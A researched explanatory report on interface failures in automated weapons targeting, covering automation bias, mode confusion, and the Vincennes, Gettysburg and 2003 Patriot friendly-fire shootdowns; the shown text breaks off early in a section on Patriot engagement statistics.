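# Human-machine interface failures in automated and autonomous weapons targeting

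## What an interface failure is and what theory predicts

A human-machine interface consists of the displays, controls, modes, alerts and symbols that a crew uses to monitor and direct a weapon system. An interface failure is a harmful error made likely by how the interface presents information or accepts commands, even if the sensors and code worked as specified. The problem is acute in weapons that find, classify and engage targets automatically, because their crews see very little of the world beyond the screen. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's computers held correct data on its altitude. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

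*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) sets three requirements for these interfaces. Operators must be able to see the system's state (observability), anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and change that behaviour (directability).

### From detection to abort

An engagement has six steps: detect, classify, identify, decide, fire and, if there is still time, abort. At each step, a display or control can mislead the operators, such as a ship's crew dealing with an unknown aircraft.

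Detection turns a radar return into a track, the system's running record of one object, and assigns it a track number that the crew uses to refer to it. On a crowded screen, the crew may not notice a new track among dozens of others and so start work on it late. Interference can also produce false tracks, which may look exactly like real ones.

Classifying the track means deciding what kind of object it is, such as an airliner, a fighter or a missile. If the display shows the software's best guess as a plain symbol, without indicating its certainty or basis, the crew will probably read it as a measurement. Identification means deciding whose object it is, usually with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Silence may mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a reply that the radar missed, and a single "no answer" symbol doesn't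 distinguish between them. Errors at these two steps produce misidentification.

The decision to fire often depends on a trend, since a climbing aircraft is less alarming than one diving at the ship. If a display gives altitude only as a number, with no arrow for rise or fall, the operator has to compare two readings in his head while people shout at him. If the same command readies the launcher in one mode and releases a missile in another, an operator who has lost track of the mode can fire without meaning to. An abort command that is three menus deep or gives no confirmation uses up seconds that the crew may not have.

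Puscas uses the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. An operator can read correct data accurately and still misunderstand what it means or wrongly predict what will happen next.

### Human control, automation bias and mode confusion

People control these systems in two main ways. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, defines both. With a human in the loop, the system stops and waits for a person to approve each engagement, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the system engages unless a person intervenes, as in Patriot's automatic mode. (If nobody can watch the weapon and stop it in time, the human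 is out of the loop.)

The term "autonomous weapon" spans these categories. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term is still disputed, but for interface questions the position of the human matters more than the label.

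Neither arrangement guarantees control. Scharre adds that approval counts only if the operator has enough information to make an informed decision. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, supervision on the loop requires situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. The interface provides the mechanism and much of the awareness, and a bad interface leaves the operator less time to intervene.

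Two kinds of error recur in the literature, automation bias and mode confusion. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. It is most dangerous when time is short, because checking is the first task a hurried operator skips. Mode confusion is acting on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in, so that a command has an unintended effect.

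A 2017 collision at sea shows how a change of mode can confuse operators, though no weapon was involved. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) recounts how the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched the ship's navigation system to its backup mode. In that mode crew members at different stations could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. The ship swung into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision." The board also found that the watchstanders were acutely fatigued, and other investigators found gaps in their training. The interface was one of several causes, as is usually the case.

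### Why a human partner may not prevent accidents

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examines how autonomous weapons might harm people unintentionally. Diplomats discussing these weapons in Geneva had mostly argued about who would answer for an unlawful attack by a machine. The report uses "failure" for any loss of intended function, whether it starts in the code, in the crew or in the interaction between them. An accident is a failure that harms people unintentionally, or at a time or place nobody intended.

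A diagram in the paper, based on a meeting of experts, lists poor interface design and automation bias among the possible causes of failure, along with coding errors, poor training, jamming, spoofing and civilian objects that resemble targets. It does not indicate the relative importance of each cause.

The argument itself is more useful. UNIDIR attacks what engineers call the substitution myth, the belief that automation simply takes over a piece of human work and leaves the rest unchanged. In practice it changes the human's work, often into something harder. David Woods, a specialist in how people work with automated systems, identified three conditions which together make "automation surprises" especially likely:

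- the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its human partner;
- the user has gaps in his or her model of how the machine behaves in different situations;
- the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Suppose an air defence system automatically switches to a new target when a faster one appears. Its operator was never taught that rule, and the screen shows only the current target, without announcing the switch. The operator presses "engage" with the old target in mind. A notice on the screen or a lesson on the rule might have prevented the mistake. Of the three conditions, the interface designer has the most control over the feedback, while the military requirement usually determines the autonomy. Feedback can also have a drawback in war, since a commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator watch a distant weapon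 and stop it.

UNIDIR also questions treating the human in the loop as a backup for when the machine fails. Redundancy adds unforeseen interactions, and people who believe they have a backup tend to take more risks. UNIDIR concludes that human-machine teams "would, on their own, likely be insufficient in preventing lethal accidents."

UNIDIR argues from aircraft autopilots, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. It does not analyse the Vincennes or Patriot shootdowns, though both were well documented by 2016, so its argument about weapons rests on analogy. The analogy understates the danger in one respect, because adversaries routinely try to jam or deceive weapons but not nuclear plants. It may also overstate the danger, because autopilots have made flying safer, as Scharre notes, even though they have played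 a part in bad accidents. A list of accidents involving automation therefore cannot show that crews would do better with less of it.

### Damage potential and the human as fail-safe

Scharre assumes that some failures will happen and asks how much damage a malfunctioning system could cause before a human operator can correct it, which he calls its damage potential. This depends on the inherent hazard of the system's task and surroundings (a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser) and on the time from failure to correction. For weapons, it also depends on the speed of engagements, the stock of ammunition and the geographic reach.

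In a hypothetical example, a battery that can fire every 10 seconds has a fault that makes it classify friendly aircraft as hostile. Its crew needs 60 seconds from the first wrong shot to understand the fault and stop the system. With the crew on the loop, the battery fires without waiting for approval, so it takes six wrong shots, at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds, provided it has enough missiles and there are enough aircraft in range. If the battery must wait for approval, the operator may be fooled into approving the first shot, but the battery won't fire again while the crew works out what happened, so it takes at most one wrong shot.

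The number of wrong shots depends partly on the interface. If a better display lets the crew diagnose the fault in 20 seconds, the supervised battery fires two wrong shots. If the operator in the loop approves every prompt as it comes, one every 10 seconds, the total returns to six despite formal human control.

The example leaves out the risk of waiting for approval. During a real missile volley, pausing to approve each shot could let some missiles through. Scharre acknowledges this risk. By his count, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with supervised modes, because a mass attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

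Where time allows, he wants a person in the loop as a fail-safe, which he compares to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. Requiring a person to approve each engagement can keep one error from being repeated in many. His best example comes from the Kosovo air campaign of 1999. An American weapons officer was using the picture from a bomb's nose camera to steer it towards what he had been told was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed the outline of a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The fail-safe worked because the display showed him the steeple while he could still change the bomb's course.

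UNIDIR questions how often those conditions hold. Operators of complex systems usually have an incomplete picture of what the machine is doing, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and overrate their understanding of how things work. If they are held responsible for a machine they cannot understand, they become scapegoats. Yet UNIDIR grants that individual people's intuition has averted nuclear disaster more than once, and Scharre says that an operator with unwarranted trust in automation is in the loop "in name only." Scharre's claim that people limit the damage after a failure is compatible with UNIDIR's view that their presence is not enough to prevent one.

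They disagree on an empirical question, which is how quickly a crew notices that a normally reliable system has gone wrong. Puscas gives a reason to expect crews to be slow, which researchers call the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

The obvious answer is better design, which the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires. The interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must give transparent feedback and be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they perform and which the system performs. These requirements come close to remedying Woods's second and third conditions. However, Puscas warns against taking "understandable" to mean "simple." Many specialists hold that a simple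 display for a complicated system only hides the complexity from the people who will have to deal with it.

### Three rival explanations

Why do such accidents happen at all? Three theories compete, and they send an investigator to different places.

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for accidents that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually produce. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot see. Tight coupling means there is no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can respond. Perrow's standard case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which was partly an interface failure. A repair tag covered the light showing that a cooling valve was closed, and the light for another valve, which was stuck open, had failed. Operators facing about 2,000 alarms took eight minutes to find the closed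 valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. The theory predicts that a better panel would help, but that the next accident would come from a combination of failures the panel was not designed to show.

Theorists of high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They hold that some institutions run hazardous technology safely for long periods because they worry constantly about failure, learn from near misses and defer to experienced people at the front line. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, in 1963 and lost one more submarine in the next 40 years, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. The record is impressive but comes from one small community, and Scharre doubts that every force fielding autonomous weapons could copy it.

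Ding thinks both schools start too late, because they study systems already in service, while software specialists trace most safety-critical decisions to early design. He blames waterfall development, in which contractors build software in fixed stages and users test it only near the end. By his account, this leads to accidents because contractors who rarely hear from users build confusing interfaces and fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and because a redesign is too expensive by the time testers report a hazard.

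His example from the 1991 Gulf War shows the mechanism, though it has little to do with displays. A timing error in a Patriot battery's software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. The battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

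| Explanation | Where the decisive choices lie | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | In the system's design and in its operation | New and unexpected interactions between parts |
| High-reliability organisations | In training and operation after the system enters service | Ill-prepared operators whose mistakes escalate |
| Waterfall development (Ding) | In contracts and software requirements, often a decade or more earlier | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |

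Ding admits that the causes overlap and that the theories are hard to separate. He first looks for evidence that only his own theory predicts, namely a known flaw that did not make the system more complex and that more training could not have fixed. The test is fair, but he applies it to only three accidents and one success, all American. The success is a flight-planning tool used in the 2021 Kabul evacuation. Its developers fixed an outage within 12 hours by working directly with its users, though Ding concedes that a single mission proves little about safety over years. If most American military software came from waterfall projects, as he says, then so did the systems that never had a serious accident, and waterfall development alone cannot explain why one crew fired and another did not.

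A single defect, such as the altitude figure with no arrow for rise or fall, can fit all three accounts. Ding would ask whether any operator saw the display before the contractor finalised its design. A high-reliability theorist would ask why the crew had not practised working out the trend themselves. Perrow's followers would ask what else had to go wrong that day before the missing arrow mattered.

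## Two Aegis shootdowns: an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a Navy jet in 2024

Aegis is the US Navy's main air defence system for warships. It links a radar to computers, display consoles and missile launchers, and can track hundreds of contacts at once. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes used it to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both times the ship's captain, not the system, decided to fire.

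### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The main source for the 1988 shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The investigators had tapes from the ship's computers, which recorded the aircraft's movements and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not show what the captain and his senior advisers had called up on their own consoles. Nobody had recorded the crew's internal voice circuit, so the account of what people said to each other rests mostly on memory.

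In the timeline below, distances are in nautical miles and times are GMT, three and a half hours behind Iran.

| Time | Range | Altitude | Speed | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | – | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator marks it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | 303 knots | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | 334 knots | An operator reports a military IFF reply and an F-14 fighter |
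| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | 350 knots | The ship proposes to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 ft | 360 knots | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 14 miles | 12,000 ft | 382 knots | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 385 knots | The first missile leaves the ship |
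| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | 383 knots | The first missile hits |

The Vincennes crew faced several difficulties that the ship's displays did not cause. When the Airbus took off, the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, where the crew works the displays. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there a week earlier. The airliner left 27 minutes late and did not answer the ship's warnings. American ships had standing instructions to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

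Captain Will Rogers's crew told him that an F-14 was heading for his ship, gaining speed and losing altitude. But the aircraft was climbing the whole time, and Aegis recorded the climb correctly.

### An altitude with no trend

Operators read the altitude as a number on the character read-out, a small text panel on the console. The panel did not show whether the number was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out themselves.

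Aegis put the aircraft at 8,400 feet at 25 miles and 9,200 feet at 22 miles. At 360 knots, or six miles a minute, the aircraft covered those three miles in 30 seconds, so its 800-foot gain meant it was climbing at about 1,600 feet a minute. This calculation is easy at a desk but harder for someone who has looked at other tracks between the two readings, and misremembering the first reading can make a climb look like a descent.

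That may have happened. One operator later recalled a peak of 12,000 feet at 25 miles, where Aegis had 8,400, followed by a descent. Anyone who started from 12,000 and then read the true figure at 20 miles, 10,000 feet, would conclude that the aircraft had dropped 2,000 feet. An arrow calculated from the computer's own stored readings would have pointed up. (His memory may, of course, have gone wrong after the event rather than during it.)

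Fogarty suggested another explanation for the same mistake. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was the main source of the descent reports, may have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two on his own panel. This is plausible because, as the aircraft closed from 15 miles to 10, it was flying at between 11,000 and 13,000 feet. Its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were therefore similar numbers, and the falling range could be mistaken for a descent.

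Four large screens, each 42 inches square, gave the captain and his advisers the overall picture. They showed each track's position and heading but could not show its altitude in real time. They could also show a typed label, and at 06:50 a crew member labelled the airliner "F-14," which was a guess. To check the airliner's altitude, a senior officer had to turn to a text panel. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the captain's air defence adviser never did so, although the panel was directly in front of him.

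The missing trend indicator made a mistake easier, but the crew could still detect the climb by comparing two altitude readings. The ship's own radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. One officer saw the figure rising slowly, jumped up and told the captain that this was possibly a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

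### A military reply from the airfield

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 largely because of the IFF equipment. Aircraft answer an IFF challenge in one of several modes. Mode II is military, while airliners use Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But at about 06:50 the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

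Fogarty's team worked out how the equipment could have attached another aircraft's reply to the airliner:

1. The supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas. This placed a "range gate," the window of distance from which his set accepted replies, over the airfield.
2. He left the symbol selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship with the airliner, but the gate stayed behind, because an operator had to move it by hand.
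3. Atmospheric conditions that day were trapping radio waves near the sea surface, an effect called ducting, which carries them unusually far. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore reach the ship.
4. The set displayed that reply while the airliner was still the selected track, and the supervisor took it for the airliner's.

This explanation remains an inference because nobody has identified the aircraft that sent the reply, but the taped record of the supervisor's settings supports it. The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner. The coordinator challenged the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label stayed. This fault fits the definition of an interface failure better than any other on the Vincennes. The equipment worked as designed, and an operator watching a moving symbol had little reason to suspect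 that his set was still receiving replies from the airfield.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, denied that the error was critical. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, he argued that the track would have remained an assumed enemy without the error, and that an attacker could send a Mode III reply as a disguise. His argument holds for the formal classification but probably understates the error's effect on the crew. Fogarty found that the supervisor and the coordinator became convinced they were facing an F-14 after the Mode II report. If that conviction then led the coordinator to misread the altitude, the stray reply contributed to that mistake as well as to the misidentification.

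### Two aircraft numbered 4474

A second aircraft may also have been involved. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a radio data link, Link 11. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computers matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later a British ship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. Fogarty's timeline records all of these events.

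Kristen Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, later reconstructed what followed in a master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), drawing largely on interviews with Rogers. By his account, the crew received no alert that the airliner's track number had changed. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An unidentified operator typed 4474 into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The console then displayed data on the friendly aircraft, an American A-6 attack jet that was descending at about 459 knots.

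The tapes give this some support. One console called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and showed the A-6 at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two men on the Vincennes later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 in the recorded data. Stress alone does not easily explain why both men remembered speeds so close to the A-6's.

Other details fit less well. The same two men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the A-6's recorded altitude was 11,900. Fogarty traced another crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading taken while the wreckage was falling. Number 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the console called it up, before the coordinator began reporting a descent to the captain. Rogers had a reputation to defend and is not a neutral witness, though he told Dotterway that the number was only part of the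 explanation.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because two aircraft never held the same number at the same time. The theory could still be right, because it requires only that someone used an old number after it had passed to another aircraft. The swap may have started the talk of a descent, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The swap was a hazard either way, and software wasn't its only cause. According to Rogers, the Sides had broken the link's rules by using a number outside its assigned block.

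### Stress or design

The official explanation attributed the mistake mainly to the crew. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. To explain why the testimony differed from the tapes, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment."

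The failure was also partly organisational. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, where he also had to talk to higher command by radio. This left a less experienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator, who should have checked reports from the consoles. The tactical information coordinator, who thought this officer weak, began to act as the leader himself and was shouting by the end.

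The design explanation uses the same facts but focuses on why the altitude was so easy to get wrong. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on the Aegis user interface, had asked for a rate-of-change indicator during development and did not get one. Richard Pew, a psychologist who studied how people use machines, supported the design explanation in testimony to Congress. Jaffe's request is most relevant to Ding's theory that such accidents begin in early software decisions. It suggests that someone saw the gap years before the shootdown, though not that this crew would have heeded the indicator.

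Some of the record fits either account, an undertrained officer or a control panel that a frightened man could not work. To fire, the anti-air warfare coordinator had to complete a sequence of commands. He repeatedly pressed "engage" and "assign", and each time got the message "select weapon". Meanwhile, another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missile, but the requests failed because the coordinator had not finished his own steps. If anything, these failed attempts delayed the shot, but they also took up attention in the minutes when somebody might have checked the altitude.

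The investigators asked for better displays. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe insisted that the system had performed as designed, but he asked the Navy to examine an "ascending" or "descending" indication and to do more "human engineering" on the displays. He thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the recommendations as amended and sent them to the Navy, which later tested redesigned displays in experiments. His approval does not establish which changes reached the ships or when.

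Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

The best available comparison is the Sides, which had no Aegis and a simpler radar picture. Some of its crew judged from the IFF code and altitude that the aircraft was an Iranian commercial flight, and one remembered people shouting about an airliner. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, though he did not necessarily conclude that it was civilian. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, was not emitting a fighter's radar signals and would not pass close to his ship, and he knew that the F-14 had little ability to attack ships.

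So the available data did not have to be read as showing an attacking fighter, and a more advanced system did not produce a better judgement. But the comparison is a poor test of the displays, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying straight at it. The crew of the Sides was not entirely relaxed or well coordinated either. An officer had a fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft, and he later could not recall hearing his men call it a commercial flight. The most defensible reading of the 1988 shootdown is that the Vincennes crew already had strong reasons to expect an attack, and that poor displays and a stray IFF reply made a false belief easy to form and hard to correct.

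### The Gettysburg in 2024

Thirty-six years later the problem was closer to the reverse. The Gettysburg's crew had missing or unreliable data but believed it was sound. The ship was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Hours before the shootdown, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the rebel movement in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Shortly before 2 a.m. the crew mistook an F/A-18 coming in to land on the carrier for one of those missiles and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the Gettysburg passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

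The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes trouble with both systems that should have marked the jets as friendly. One was Link 16, a data link that carries the positions of friendly aircraft. It had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it was down for about three hours that evening, and that the crew tagged the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly." Observers on the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

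The other was IFF. Watchstanders described old replies that stayed on the screen, missing replies in Mode 5 (the secure military mode), and replies that the system failed to match with radar data shared between ships. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, a secondary account, adds that the crew relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

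The other sensors were little help. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

The investigators put much of the blame on preparation and command. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, had rejoined it three days earlier and had taken no part in planning the strikes. People who knew about the equipment faults did not report them properly up the chain of command. During the engagement the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The captain had objected that evening when the Navy reassigned jets from the strike to defend the ships, but the investigators concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had. They found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

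The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (colleagues willing to challenge a mistake) and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention equipment. This omission is hard to reconcile with what officers told reporters the same day. According to The War Zone, they said that the IFF fault also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

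The interface probably played a small part in the Gettysburg shootdown. Most of the technical trouble lay in faulty equipment and software. Neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts name a symbol, mode or control that misled the crew in the way the stationary IFF gate misled the supervisor on the Vincennes. The most likely interface fault is the lack of a plain warning that the IFF picture was stale or incomplete, though a proper report from the people who had noticed the faults could also have warned the crew. The altitude arrow that Crowe wanted in 1988 would not have shown the Gettysburg's crew that a friendly jet's reply was missing from their screens.

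## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and John Hawley's research

The Vincennes crew misread correct data on their computers, but in Iraq in 2003 crews accepted an error that began in the software of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The control station is a van from which a small crew runs the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries.

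During the invasion, Patriot's job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Patriot missiles also destroyed two friendly jets and killed three aircrew.

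### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The best public source on the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry. It dates the shootdown to 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, whereas Scharre gives 24 March. The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

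Patriot's software classifies an object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF challenge. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world, and a descending jet with a silent transponder met them. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew got no reply to an IFF challenge, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

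The crew had few other ways to check. Coalition aircraft used encrypted (Mode 4) and unencrypted (Mode 1) IFF replies. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications suite was still coming from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy (2013) connects these two gaps. The missing data link would normally have delivered the codes, so the crew had to obtain them some other way and type them into tabular displays. McCarthy also judged the voice relay too slow for checking a track during an apparent attack. The Mode 1 codes might not have saved the Tornado, however, because a power failure could have stopped it from replying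 in either mode. The inquiry still counted the lack of codes as a contributory factor.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. A later US Army report gives less than 10 seconds, but the British inquiry had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters because the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

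A second interface failure occurred in the Tornado's cockpit. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and the navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times. But the switches showed only what he had selected, not whether the equipment was replying. The inquiry thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason it did not reply, and found that some power failures might produce no cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could not use it without knowing about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a warning that would work in every failure mode.

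The cockpit fault is a clear case of missing feedback. The interface's contribution is harder to isolate in the Patriot van, where the symbol presented a loose match as a specific threat. The software's settings also contributed by making the match so broad, as did the training that largely led the crew to believe it.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures.

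### The order to bring launchers to ready

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how units began keeping their launchers on standby after the first shootdown to avoid repeating it. This let a battery stay in automatic mode without firing and gave commanders time for a second look, but the precaution led to the second shootdown.

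On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared on Patriot screens in central Iraq. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. Ding's *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks." The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

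The effect of the order depended on the mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers brought to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for a person to approve the shot |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires unless a person stops it |

In Hawley's account, this was mode confusion. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution also made the mistake easier, because they would not fire in either mode. The director could not tell the mode from the weapon's behaviour until the order removed the only barrier to firing.

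The missile had its own seeker, which switched on as the missile neared the supposed target. Hawley believes the seeker detected no ballistic missile, and the missile instead homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Scharre treats this explanation as possible but not established.

The official account differs from Hawley's. According to a Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile heading for itself and the unit it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident," and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard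 launch procedures, though the summary gave no details.

Central Command and Hawley both say the order came from the command centre, whereas Scharre writes only that "the human operator" brought the system to ready. The official summary records an order to launch, while Hawley describes a misunderstood order to prepare. The summary deserves priority on what the command centre ordered, so mode confusion remains Hawley's explanation rather than an official finding. His account still carries weight because his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case. Both may also be describing the same order, Central Command by its effect and Hawley by its purpose.

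The accounts of the track may also be compatible. If two radars following the F/A-18 interfered with each other, both could have shown a missile that was not there. The second report would then have raised confidence even though it was not independent evidence.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

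Scharre and Hawley also describe the modes differently. Scharre writes that the Tornado battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes a crew who had time to decide and then launched, which supports Scharre's account that a human approved the shot. For the F/A-18, Scharre writes in one passage that the battery was in "auto-fire" and in another that humans were in the loop, but if the battery was in automatic mode, its crew was on the loop rather than in it.

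### Two errors in a million, or two in eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

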